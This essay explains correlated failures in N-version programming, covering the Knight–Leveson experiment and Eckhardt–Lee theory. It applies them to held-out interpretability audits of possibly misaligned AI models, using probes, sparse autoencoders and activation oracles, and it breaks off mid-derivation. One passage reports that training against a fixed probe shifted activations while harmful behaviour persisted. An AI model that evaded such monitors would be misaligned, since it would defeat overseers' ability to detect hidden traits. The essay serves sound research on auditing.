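# Correlated failures in N-version programming and what they predict for held-out interpretability audits

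## What N-version programming assumes, and what a held-out audit assumes

N-version programming is a way of making software reliable by having several teams write the same program from the same specification, without consulting each other. The N finished programs, called versions, run side by side on the same inputs. Another program, the voter, compares their outputs and returns the majority answer. With three versions, the answer is still correct if one version is wrong and the other two are right.

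Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis introduced N-version programming in 1977 and 1978. Engineers already protected machines by installing spare parts, but a spare copy of a program contains every mistake in the original, so identical copies that receive the same input all fail together (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, *Modelling software design diversity*, 2001). Different code might contain different mistakes. Designers of safety equipment took up the idea early. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) lists pairs of programs in the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310 and in railway signalling around Gothenburg, along with proposals to use the method in shutting down nuclear reactors. The method stayed mostly within such industries because N programs cost roughly N times as much as one. Language models have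 now made programs cheap, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes people again trying out many implementations of one specification.

Some AI safety researchers hope for something similar from audits of AI models. They want to keep techniques for examining a model's internal workings out of the training process and apply them only at the end, so that if one technique misses a dangerous model, another may catch it. Anyone who multiplies the techniques' error rates assumes, as the early N-version programmers did, that things made separately seldom fail in the same place.

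### Faults, failures and two meanings of "independent"

Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) quotes what Avižienis called the "fundamental conjecture" of N-version programming, that independent programming efforts will "assure a low probability" that leftover mistakes produce similar errors in two or more versions at the same point. Elsewhere he went further and hypothesized that the errors in the versions' results would be uncorrelated. Knight and Leveson objected that no experiment could refute the conjecture, because "low probability" has no number attached. An experiment can test whether failures are uncorrelated. Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995) makes the same distinction between a weak assumption, that separate teams will make different mistakes and so their programs will seldom fail together, and a much stronger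 one, that the failures are statistically independent.

A fault is a mistake in a program's text. A failure is a wrong result, or no result, on a particular input. If a programmer types "less than" where the specification requires "less than or equal to", the program has a fault but fails only when the two quantities are equal. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), add a step between the two, the error, which is a wrong internal state that may or may not reach the output. They call a fault dormant while it produces no error. Some faults stay dormant for a long time. Littlewood and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which a third of the faults that came to light each showed up about once in 5,000 years of running.

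A program is deterministic in the sense that an input that makes it fail once will make it fail every time until someone repairs the program. Chance comes from which inputs the program receives. Littlewood and colleagues picture all possible inputs as a space containing a region where the program fails. Using the program draws inputs from this space, and the failure rate is the probability that a draw lands in the failure region. A second version has its own failure region. When a draw lands where the two regions overlap, both versions fail on the same input, which is a coincident failure whatever the cause.

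Failure independence is a claim about the size of the overlap. It holds when one version's failure on an input doesn't change the chance that the other fails on it, so that the probability of both failing is the product of the two failure rates. This is an odd thing to expect, because keeping two teams apart doesn't guarantee an overlap of exactly that size. Littlewood and colleagues remark that early practitioners assumed, without much argument, that independent work would lead to independent failures. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in 1986, and it did not hold.

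### What independence is worth

Suppose two versions each fail once in 1,000 inputs, and the system fails only when both do. If the failures are independent, the system fails once in a million inputs. If the versions fail on exactly the same inputs, the system fails once in 1,000 and is no more reliable than one version. With three versions and a majority vote, the system fails when at least two versions do. If their failures are independent, its failure rate is 3p² − 2p³, where p is the failure rate of one version, or about three in a million here.

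Assuming that two programs fail independently would greatly reduce the testing needed to show that the pair is reliable. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that an assessor who wants 99% confidence that a program fails no more than once in 1,000 demands must watch it handle about 4,600 demands without a failure. The number rises to 46,000 for once in 10,000 and, by the same rule, to about 4.6 million for once in a million. An assessor who could assume independence would test two programs on 4,600 demands each and multiply the two failure bounds to get once in a million. Littlewood and colleagues reject this multiplication and advise measuring the reliability of the pair itself.

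Most real cases lie somewhere between independence and complete overlap, and one formula covers the whole range. Call anything that can catch or miss a bad case a check. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of bad cases that two checks miss, and let φ be the correlation between their misses. Then

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ·√(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂))

Each of the two checks has a record, with a 1 for each miss and a 0 otherwise. The joint miss rate is the average of the product of the two records, which equals the product of their averages plus their covariance. The covariance is φ times the product of the two standard deviations, and a record with average p has standard deviation √(p(1−p)). The same formula holds for two versions, with failures in place of misses.

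| φ | Both fail, each failing 1 time in 1,000 | Both miss, each missing 3 times in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million | 9% |
| 0.01 | 11 in a million | 9.2% |
| 0.1 | 101 in a million | 11.1% |
| 0.3 | 301 in a million | 15.3% |
| 1 | 1,000 in a million | 30% |

If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand, a correlation of 0.01 between their failures makes joint failure eleven times as common as independence predicts. If two checks each miss three cases in ten, the same correlation hardly changes the joint rate, and even complete dependence only multiplies it by 3.3. Much of the software literature reports ratios of this kind. Bishop uses a dependency factor, which is the observed rate of coincident failure divided by the product of the separate failure rates. When both rates equal p, this factor can't exceed 1/p. A factor of 100 between two programs and a factor of 2 between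 two audit methods may therefore reflect equally strong dependence.

The correlation φ between two checks' misses can reach 1 only when both checks miss equally often. If one misses 10% of cases and the other 30%, φ is at most about 0.51, which it reaches when the worse check misses every case the better one misses. The correlation can also be negative, which means joint misses are rarer than they would be if the checks were independent. For three or more checks, the correlations between pairs no longer determine how often all of them miss together.

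### The audit held in reserve

An alignment audit is a search for traits that a model's developers did not intend and that its ordinary answers may not reveal. Interpretability methods help by working on the model's activations, the numbers its layers pass along as it processes text. In a held-out audit, developers train and correct the model without some or all of these methods, then use them after training ends.

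The reason for waiting is that training against a detector tends to spoil it. As Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability" (quoted in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*). In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), training a model against a fixed detector of harmful content soon moved its activations to the side the detector classed as harmless, but the harmful behaviour stayed. When the researchers kept refitting the detector during training, however, behaviour did improve, and a freshly fitted detector still worked afterwards. How much needs to stay in reserve is therefore open to dispute, and *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues for holding back some measures of alignment and training on others.

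*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives the arithmetic behind the plan. In its example, nine out of ten training recipes produce a misaligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. Developers who train against the test will probably get a model that passes but still has only a 10% chance of being aligned. If they instead save the test for the end and discard any model that fails, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. The post ends by suggesting that a few independent, decent detectors could be as good as one very good one. With these numbers, a second detector of the same quality would raise the 50% to 90%, and a third to nearly 99%, if the detectors' errors are independent among aligned models and among misaligned ones. A second detector that errs on exactly the same models as the first would leave the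 figure at 50%.

The hope also appears in the comments under *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, where a reply suggests that if probes break, "activation oracles might be fine". The post itself treats that as an unanswered research question, and doubts whether interpretability is yet good enough to serve as a test set at all. Five methods come up most often:

- A probe is a small classifier that turns a model's activations into a score for one property, such as dishonesty.
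- A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into a large set of features, only a few of them active at a time, which people or other models can then try to interpret.
- Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model is writing, for example one computed from the difference between honest and dishonest answers, and the auditor looks at how the output changes.
- The logit lens applies the model's last step, the one that turns activations into words, to an earlier layer, which shows what the model would have been inclined to write at that point. A newer relative, the Jacobian lens, first converts the activations into an estimate of what they would become at the final layer.
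- An activation oracle is a second language model which, as Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, describe it, takes the first model's activations as input and answers questions about them in plain language.

Activation oracles are hard to evaluate. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can score well by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activations and answering from that text, without learning anything a reader of the text couldn't tell.

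### From versions to methods

In a held-out audit, an interpretability method takes the place of a program version, and a model with a hidden trait takes the place of an input. A failure is a miss, where the method reports no problem in a model that has one. The stream of inputs a program meets in use corresponds to the range of bad models that real training might produce. Nobody knows that range, so researchers substitute model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known bad trait. How well these resemble bad models that arise in real training is a separate concern.

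A miss in an audit is less clear-cut than a program's failure. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent one auditing tool at a time, let it question a model organism, and counted a success if any of its ten final guesses captured the hidden behaviour. They ran each combination of tool and model 16 times because the outcome varied. A miss may therefore come from the agent and not the tool. Like separate programming teams, three of the tools also had a starting point in common, since the sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracle each worked from activations on 50 generic investigation prompts. If a trait leaves no trace on such prompts, all three are likely to miss it, however different their mathematics.

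The comparison is loose partly because a voter needs a majority, whereas an audit can raise the alarm when any one method flags the model, so a bad model gets through only if every method misses it. Some software systems also work this way. In the reactor protection design that Littlewood and colleagues analyse, two versions run on separate equipment and either can order a shutdown. Bishop finds that a pair of versions that takes the safe action at any disagreement is up to three times less likely to be defeated by faults than three versions that vote. Held-out audits work like these shutdown systems, so the joint miss rate in the formula above is the right quantity for them. Raising the alarm when any method flags a model also produces more false alarms. Five methods that each wrongly flag 10% of sound models would together flag 41% of them if their errors were independent.

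The other difference is the number of test cases available. Knight and Leveson ran their programs on a million inputs. AuditBench has 56 models, and earlier work had only a handful. *How to train your model organism* (2026) covers 163 candidates, all built around biased clinical reasoning. To be 99% confident that a set of methods jointly misses fewer than one bad model in ten, an auditor would have to see it catch 44 in a row. For fewer than one in a hundred, the auditor would need about 460. Those models should be independent draws from the range of possible bad models, but the 56 in AuditBench share 14 behaviours.

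Estimating φ from so few cases is also hard. Consider two methods that each miss 30% of models, a lower miss rate than any single tool achieved in AuditBench. Among 56 models, we would expect both methods to miss the same model about five times if their misses were independent, and about nine times if the correlation were 0.3. Chance in the choice of models could easily produce a difference that large.

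## The Knight–Leveson experiment and the dispute about it

Several groups had written one program in several versions before 1985, but none had designed a study to test whether the versions failed independently. In two of the studies that Knight and Leveson reviewed, the researchers assumed independence and accepted an answer as correct whenever both versions gave it, so they could not detect a mistake that both versions shared. Other groups found shared faults, but their studies had a different purpose and didn't allow a statistical test.

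The answer mattered for budgets as well as safety. Some advocates of writing two versions wanted to test them by comparing their outputs on huge numbers of inputs, without anyone checking the results by hand. Some thought each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, because voting would make up the difference. One proposal was to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyists.

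### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

John Knight at the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson at the University of California, Irvine, chose a program for an imaginary anti-missile system, which a real project might want in several versions. The program reads up to 100 radar echoes as points on a plane and checks whether each of fifteen "launch interceptor conditions" holds, for instance whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. It then combines the fifteen results, using rules supplied in the input, to determine whether to unlock the launch button. The problem came from an aerospace company, and the Research Triangle Institute had already used it in a study with three versions. Ambiguities in the specification had caused trouble in that study, so Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification.

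Students in graduate and final-year computer science classes wrote nine Pascal programs at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other but let them use any reference book, since two companies writing the same program might well use the same book. Students emailed their questions, and if a question exposed a flaw in the specification, everyone received the answer.

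Each student got fifteen sample inputs with the correct outputs. Each finished program then had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated acceptance tests. A common set would have removed the same faults from every version and hidden part of what the researchers wanted to measure. The students also had to use a supplied function for comparing decimal numbers, because rounding differences alone had made programs in the earlier study disagree.

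For the main run, every program processed the same million random inputs, which took fifteen computers from May to September 1984. A twenty-eighth program, the "gold" program, had already been run on several million test cases in the earlier study and supplied the correct answers. For each input, a program had to produce 241 yes/no results: a 15-by-15 table, a list of fifteen, and the launch decision. Knight and Leveson counted a failure if any of the 241 differed from the gold program's or if the program crashed. They estimated that a working system would encounter an unusual radar event about every ten minutes, so a million such events would represent about twenty years of use.

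### How often the programs failed together

The programs were more reliable than the students who wrote them expected. Twenty-one students estimated the reliability of their own programs, and the median estimate was 95%. Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. The worst, version 22, failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. Together the versions failed 18,962 times, an average of about 702 failures per version.

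To test independence, the researchers took each version's observed failure rate and worked out how often two or more versions should fail on the same input if the failures were unrelated. With failure rates p₁ to p₂₇, the probability that no version fails on an input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

The probability P₁ that exactly one version fails is the sum, over all 27 versions, of the probability that that version fails and the others succeed. The probability that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. Putting the 27 failure counts into these formulas gives the middle column below.

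| Versions failing on the same input | Inputs expected under independence | Inputs observed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 981,165 | 983,539 |
| One | 18,708 | 15,206 |
| Two | 126 | 551 |
| Three | 0.45 | 343 |
| Four or more | 0.001 | 361 |

Both columns contain the same 18,962 failures, but in the experiment they were concentrated on fewer inputs. Two or more versions failed on 1,255 inputs, whereas independence predicts about 127. Shape of Code reached the same prediction in a 2026 recalculation. Three or more versions failed on 704 inputs, which under independence would probably not have happened even once in the run. On two inputs, eight of the 27 versions failed.

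If the versions failed independently, the number of inputs that defeat two or more of them would vary from run to run with a standard deviation of about 11. Knight and Leveson reported that the observed number was 100.51 standard deviations above the expected one. They called this distance z, and a z of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. Shape of Code points out that the approximation behind z is poor when failures are this rare, but that this doesn't matter when the gap is so large. However, z grows with the number of inputs, so it is a poor guide to the strength of the dependence.

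The researchers listed how often each Virginia program failed on the same input as each Irvine program. In 90 of these pairs, both programs failed at least once during the run, and in 54 of the 90 they never failed together. The other 36 range from near independence to complete overlap. In this selection of pairs, the last column gives the correlation φ between the two programs' failures.

| Virginia and Irvine versions | Failures of each | Joint failures expected | Joint failures observed | φ |
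|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 0.3 | 323 | 0.59 |
| 7 and 12 | 71 and 427 | 0.03 | 71 | 0.41 |
| 3 and 20 | 2,297 and 936 | 2.1 | 325 | 0.22 |
| 3 and 22 | 2,297 and 9,656 | 22 | 52 | 0.006 |
| 6 and 22 | 1,149 and 9,656 | 11 | 15 | 0.001 |

Every time version 8 failed, version 20 failed too, although their programmers didn't know each other and worked on opposite sides of the United States. Version 22, the least reliable program, failed almost independently of version 6. Versions 3 and 8, both from Virginia, account for about 90% of the joint failures between the two schools. Shared teaching can't explain these joint failures, since every shared fault the researchers had found by then occurred in programs from both universities.

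### What a vote of three was worth

Voting can still reduce failures when versions do not fail independently. In a 1990 reply to their critics, Knight and Leveson gave an average failure rate of 0.0007 for one version and 0.00004 for three versions that vote.

The 27 programs can form 2,925 different groups of three, and a group fails on an input when at least two of its members do. By Knight and Leveson's 1986 counts, the average group failed on about 37 inputs per million, compared with 702 for a single version, so voting cut the failure rate by a factor of about 19. If the versions had failed independently, the average group would have failed on about 1.1 inputs per million, about 640 times lower than a single version's rate. Assuming independence would therefore have underestimated the groups' failure rate by a factor of more than thirty.

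The result is similar for a pair of versions when either one can trigger a shutdown. On average, a pair failed together on 13 inputs per million, 36 times the 0.36 expected if failures were independent. For two versions with the average failure rate, that joint rate implies a correlation of only about 0.02, too weak to detect in a study with a few hundred inputs.

### Why the programs failed on the same inputs

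The researchers traced the failures to 45 faults. The number of faults in a program was a poor predictor of how often it failed: version 26 had seven faults and failed 883 times, while version 22 had three and failed 9,656 times. Some faults were ordinary slips. One programmer typed `y[i]` where the program needed `y[j]`, passing the wrong coordinate to a function. That version had passed all 200 acceptance tests, but it failed 1,297 times in a million tests.

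About half of the faults occurred in two or more versions. Bishop counts eight similar faults, the most widespread of them in four versions. Knight and Leveson describe two shared faults in detail, and these had very different consequences.

Four programmers compared the cosines of angles where the specification asked for a comparison of the angles themselves. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the cosine hardly changes near 0 and 180 degrees. For example, the cosine of 0 degrees is 1, and that of 0.05 degrees is 0.9999996. A comparison that ignores tiny differences can therefore treat two cosines as equal when it would treat the angles as different. The fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times.

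The other shared fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this from the angle that two of the points make at the third, which is 0 or 180 degrees when the points are in line. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake caused one version to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first version also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

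Programs can therefore share a mistake but rarely fail together, and they can also fail together because of different mistakes. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examined the faults behind the failures and found some cases where programmers had made equivalent logical errors, which suggested that parts of the problem were harder than others. It also found apparently different errors whose failures were statistically correlated. The researchers attributed these correlations to inputs that are special cases and cause difficulty in several parts of the solution at once. Knight and Leveson write that the correlations puzzled them at first, because some of the faults were in unrelated parts of the programs. They came to see that the faults were related by the computation each program carried out for a given input, regardless of which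 statement was wrong.

Earlier work on the same programs had shown what such special cases look like. *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) includes a study in which Knight and Paul Ammann held most of an input fixed, varied two of the radar coordinates, and marked where a program failed. For the faults they mapped, the failures filled patches with no correct answers inside. The patches varied so much in size that a grid with steps of 0.2 was fine enough for one fault, while another needed steps of a millionth. Two different faults that cause failures near the same awkward arrangement of points can easily produce overlapping patches.

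Bishop describes another mechanism, error masking, that needs no shared difficulty. Suppose a result is "yes" whenever any one of many conditions holds. If a program gets one condition wrong, the mistake shows only when all the other conditions are false, because otherwise the answer is "yes" anyway. Say the others are all false on 1% of inputs, and two programs make unrelated internal errors on a tenth of inputs each. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000, and if their failures were independent, both would fail on one in a million. But on the 1% of inputs where mistakes can show, both are wrong a hundredth of the time, so they fail together on one input in 10,000, a hundred times more often than if their failures were independent.

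The launch interceptor specification is full of such either-or conditions. Bishop calculates that masking could raise its rate of joint failure by a factor of ten to a hundred, and suggests that the problem may be close to a worst case for masking. The factor of 36 for the average pair lies within his range. His analysis is a good reason not to expect as much dependence in other programs, but most programs contain some masking, so their failures can't be assumed independent.

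### The objections from UCLA

Nearly all of the published criticism came from Algirdas Avižienis, whose group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had developed N-version programming, and from his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. It appeared in conference papers, technical reports and a dissertation. Knight and Leveson answered point by point in 1990 and complained that their critics kept repeating mistakes the two had already corrected in private.

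The main criticism was that the experiment had not tested N-version programming. Avižienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, presents the method as a strict development process. A coordinating team writes the specification, answers all questions in writing and runs the reviews and acceptance tests. The programming teams may not communicate with each other, and the coordinators store every message so that they can later trace a "fault leak", such as a casual conversation or a faulty compiler that two teams shared. Because the 1986 paper documented no such rules, he concludes that its numbers measured only "the quality of their casual programming process and their classroom programmers". He also objects to the word "experiment" because, he argues, nobody could repeat the procedure.

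Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the published definition, which Avižienis himself quotes in the same article. They had also kept the programmers apart, some of them by 3,000 miles, and had handled questions in writing. The objection that nobody could repeat the procedure fails, because they had published it along with the specification, and a NASA-led group that included Kelly had since rejected independence with its own programs. The objection about process is harder to dismiss, since a stricter process might well leave fewer faults for versions to share. But that is a prediction, and in 1990 nobody had run the controlled comparison that could confirm it. Brilliant and colleagues judged that minor changes to the development environment would not do much to reduce correlated failures.

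### Students, tests and the size of the problem

The critics also objected to the programmers. The 1986 versions were a class project, with each student working alone for one term, whereas the UCLA group's latest study used teams of two, who were paid to work full time for twelve weeks in the summer. Knight and Leveson had anticipated part of this objection in 1986, reporting that 21 of their programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees. In their 1990 reply, they noted that the UCLA programmers were students too, and doubted that pay or the time of year would make people less likely to make similar mistakes. They also described an Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional experience whose program's failures were correlated with those of a program by a Virginia student who had none.

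One such pair proves little, but critics who make this objection confuse how often programs fail with how often they fail together. Shape of Code notes that later studies with human programmers found much lower error rates, and suggests that the difference arose because Knight and Leveson used students. If so, professionals would have produced fewer failures, but those failures might have overlapped just as much. Knight and Leveson suspected that students make more random errors than professionals do, but they had no more data for this than their critics had for the opposite view.

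Joseph called 200 acceptance tests "completely unacceptable" for life-critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedure would be inadequate for such software, but explained that the students had tested their own programs first and that the 200 cases served only to screen out unsuitable programs. They also argued that their programs' low failure rates showed that their testing was as good as the critics'. That argument is weak because the studies used different problems, and programs for an easy problem can have low failure rates even with little testing.

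The complaint has some merit, since a program that fails once in 1,000 inputs has an 82% chance of passing 200 random tests, and even version 22 had about one chance in seven. More tests would have caught more faults. But testing finds frequent failures first, and the faults that remain may be the ones programmers tend to share. Knight and Leveson suggested in 1986 that compilers and tests catch unique slips more easily than shared misconceptions. In their reply, they cite Timothy Shimeall and Leveson's 1988 study of eight programs, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures.

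The two sides disagreed less about the size of the problem than their exchange suggests. Avižienis and Lyu contrasted Knight and Leveson's six-page specification and 327-line program with their own 64-page specification and programs of at least 1,250 lines. Knight and Leveson answered that both were small by industrial standards, where a medium-sized program has at least 50,000 lines. They had already said in 1986 that their result applied only to small pieces of large systems.

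Joseph also objected to the definition of failure. He argued that an N-version system gives a wrong result only if the wrong answers are similar, since a voter that receives three different answers can detect the error. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which produces no answer has also failed. They are right about flight controls, but Joseph's distinction matters for a reactor that shuts down safely on any disagreement. The distinction made no difference in this experiment, as the outcome was identical when a Virginia student repeated the voting separately for each of the 241 results, counting two versions as failing together only if they got the same result wrong.

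### The UCLA six-language study

The critics' best evidence was their own study, in which six teams at UCLA each wrote an automatic landing program for an airliner in a different language (Pascal, C, Ada, Modula-2, Prolog and T). The researchers removed 82 faults before acceptance, of which only one pair was identical. Tests after acceptance found five more faults, including another identical pair, and code inspection found six unrelated ones. Bishop attributes the two common faults to illegible text and a failure to respond to a change in the specification, both procedural problems. The group then revised its process to prevent both. Avižienis and Lyu contrasted the small number of identical faults with Knight and Leveson's result.

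Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA researchers had counted faults, while independence is a property of failures. A voter compares outputs, and the cosine fault shows how weakly faults and failures can be connected. The UCLA papers gave no failure rates. Knight and Leveson discussed the UCLA study alongside two earlier ones from the same group, Chen's from 1978 and Kelly's from 1983. None of the three tested for independence.

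| Study | Versions | Inputs | Failure rate of one version | Failure rate of three versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 1,000,000 | 0.0007 | 0.00004 |
| Chen | 7 | 32 | not reported | 0.10 |
| Kelly | 18 | 100 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| UCLA six-language study | 6 | 1,000 | not reported | not reported |

Kelly may have chosen difficult inputs on purpose, as Knight and Leveson concede, so his rates are not comparable with theirs. The number of inputs in the six-language study matters more. An average pair of programs from the 1986 experiment failed together on 13 inputs per million. Six such programs form fifteen pairs, so a test of 1,000 random inputs would show a joint failure less than one time in five. The UCLA researchers could therefore have found no joint failures even if their programs were as dependent as those of 1986.

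The identical faults also made up a larger share of the faults found after acceptance (two of eleven) than of those removed before it (two of 82). This fits the idea that shared mistakes are the last to be removed, though the numbers are too small to be strong evidence.

Knight and Leveson also objected that the UCLA specification left the teams little room to differ. It prescribed exact algorithms for basic operations and required the versions to compare intermediate results at fixed points, where a version that had gone wrong would recover by adopting the internal values of the others. The UCLA researchers concluded in their own report that part of the specification had been too detailed and had limited diversity. Versions built so much alike will seldom disagree, and comparing them with each other will not reveal a fault they all share. Avižienis accepts the general principle that a specification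 should state what a program must do and leave out how. The Virginia and Irvine teams had more freedom by that standard, and their programs still failed together.

### How far the result reaches

The 1986 finding survived the dispute. No critic showed that the counts were wrong or that independent failures could have produced them. Bishop, reviewing the field five years after the reply, thought the experiment had done a service to computing by showing that nobody can assume versions fail independently.

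The claim that the specification played no part in the shared faults has held up less well. Knight and Leveson attributed the cosine fault to a poor grasp of numerical analysis and the 180-degree fault to a poor grasp of geometry, and said that none of the common faults came from ambiguity. But the gold program determined what counted as correct, even in borderline cases where two reasonable methods round differently. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and found that the specification doesn't state which of two angles a program should compare. The two choices agree in exact arithmetic but can disagree under the supplied comparison function. Some of the 1986 failures may therefore have been disagreements about an unclear instruction. They also might not have mattered much in use, because new radar data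 would arrive continuously and, as Bishop points out, a borderline discrepancy would only delay a launch by a few cycles.

For the problem they had set, Knight and Leveson rejected independence with 99% confidence, but they said they didn't know whether the result would extend to other programs. They concluded that an N-version system may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that N-version programming doesn't work. They thought more versions might make up the loss if designers allowed for joint failures when calculating how many were needed. An early text of the paper advised against using the method in crucial systems until there was more evidence. The journal version restricted this advice to systems whose reliability analysis assumes independence.

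Knight and Leveson were blunter about aviation in their 1990 reply. US regulators required that catastrophic failures of critical systems in airliners be "extremely improbable", which in practice meant no more than one in a billion hours of flight. Knight and Leveson wrote that nobody had shown N-version programming could guarantee this level of reliability, and that they knew only of counterexamples. They also noted that, apart from the Shimeall and Leveson study, no university experiment had tested whether the money would be better spent on improved testing or formal verification.

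Knight and Leveson had already suggested in their 1986 paper that software might need an equivalent of the method hardware engineers use to prevent components from failing together. Those engineers study how the components fail together and change the designs until they no longer do, rather than relying on separate development to make the designs differ by chance. Applying this to software would require an explanation of why some inputs cause many programs to fail at once. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee, two theorists at NASA, had begun to work one out in 1985.

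## Why separately written programs fail together: the probability models

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved that if some inputs are harder to get right than others, separately written programs will on average fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

Two programs given the same input can be modelled as two coins tossed under the same condition, with tails standing for failure. Suppose each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Over many rounds each coin lands tails half the time, so independence predicts two tails in 25% of rounds. The true figure is 26%, the average of 0.4² and 0.6². Neither coin affects the other, but when the first lands tails, the condition is more likely to be the one that favours tails,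 so the second is more likely to land tails too.

### The difficulty function

This theory treats both the input a program receives and the program itself as random. It treats the program as random because whoever commissions it can't know in advance which faults it will contain. Eckhardt and Lee model writing a program as a random draw from the population of all programs that programmers might produce from the same specification.

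The difficulty function θ(x) is the probability that a program drawn in this way fails on input x. If a thousand teams wrote the program and thirty of their versions failed on x, θ(x) would be about 0.03. Littlewood and colleagues give a toy case in which a team can produce only four programs, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. An input on which the first three programs fail and the fourth succeeds has a difficulty of 0.7. Difficulty depends on the programmers as well as the input. Programmers with different training or tools would produce the four programs with different probabilities, which could make the same input easier or harder.

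The result follows in four steps:

1. One program receives a random input X. Its chance of failing is the average difficulty, p = E[θ(X)], where E stands for the average over inputs, weighted by how often each occurs.
2. Two programs, drawn independently, receive the same known input x. Each fails with probability θ(x), and the draws are independent, so both fail with probability θ(x)².
3. The two programs receive a random input. Averaging step 2 over inputs, both fail with probability E[θ(X)²].
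4. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Rearranging this gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ) = p² + Var(θ)

Independence predicts p², and the variance is the error in that prediction. A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if θ is the same for every input that can occur. Separately written programs therefore fail independently, on average, only if all inputs are equally hard. Anyone who multiplies two failure rates to estimate how often both programs fail is assuming this.

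Step 2 assumes that, on any given input, one program's failure gives no information about the other's. Advocates of N-version programming could ask no more of separate teams. Littlewood and colleagues call this a strong reading of "independent development", which some advocates might regard as an unattainable ideal. Even under this assumption, the programs fail together too often, so keeping the teams further apart can't solve the problem.

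### How large the error can be

Suppose 1% of inputs have a difficulty of 0.5, so that half of all programs fail on each one, and the other 99% have a difficulty of 0.001. On average, a program fails on 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00599 of inputs, or about six in a thousand. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.00599² of inputs, which is 36 in a million. The rate in this example is 0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.001², or 2,501 in a million. That is about 70 times the independent figure, and nearly all of it comes from the hard 1%.

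A second program has a 0.6% chance of failing on a random input. If the first program has failed on that input, there is an 83% chance that the input is one of the hard ones, so the second program's chance of failing rises to 42%. The correlation φ between the failures of two programs drawn from a population is Var(θ) / [p(1 − p)], which is 0.41 in this example.

Independence can be a poor assumption even when no input is nearly this hard. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies in practice, so they made up a distribution they thought reasonable. In it, 98.98% of inputs cause no failures, and no input causes more than one program in ten to fail. The average program fails on about 200 inputs in a million. By the formula above, two programs fail together on about 6 in a million. Assuming independence would give 0.04, which is too low by a factor of about 145, even though the correlation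 between failures is only 0.03.

Eckhardt and Lee used this distribution to calculate that a voting system would need 17 versions to fail less than once in a billion inputs. If the versions failed independently, five would be enough. Five versions cut the failure rate by about two orders of magnitude, compared with more than five orders of magnitude under independence.

### When adding versions stops helping

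The failure rate of a majority vote among three versions is the average of 3θ² − 2θ³ over all inputs. The independence calculation instead applies the formula to the average failure rate p. In the example with the hard 1%, three voting versions fail on 5,003 inputs in a million, only slightly fewer than the 5,990 for one version, while the independence calculation gives 107.

Voting achieves so little because a majority of any odd number of versions is wrong half the time on an input with a difficulty of 0.5. The failure rate therefore can't fall below 5,000 in a million, however many versions the designer adds. On inputs with a difficulty above 0.5, adding versions makes failure more likely. If 60% of programs fail on an input, a vote of three fails on it 65% of the time, and that rate approaches 100% as the number of versions grows. Eckhardt and Lee construct one case in which seven versions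 are better than any other number, and another in which a single program is better than any vote.

They also prove that if no input has a difficulty above 0.5, a vote among an odd number of versions fails no more often, on average, than one version does. The same holds if some inputs are harder than that, as long as inputs a given distance above 0.5 are no more common than inputs the same distance below it.

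A system that fails only when every version fails doesn't have this problem, because its failure rate is the average of θᴺ, which can't rise as the number of versions N grows. But adding versions can help far less than it would if failures were independent. In the example, each version after the first roughly halves the failure rate, because half of all programs fail on the hard inputs. With independent failures, each new version would divide the rate by 167. Adding versions doesn't help at all on inputs where every program in the population fails.

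### Two methods instead of one

Eckhardt and Lee's theory covers teams that differ only by chance. A manager can instead force diversity by requiring different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing, as Airbus did for the flight control software of the A320. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends the theory to this case.

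Each method has its own population of possible programs and therefore its own difficulty function, θA(x) for method A and θB(x) for method B. On a known input, a program from each population fails with probability θA(x)θB(x), by the same reasoning as before. Averaging over inputs gives

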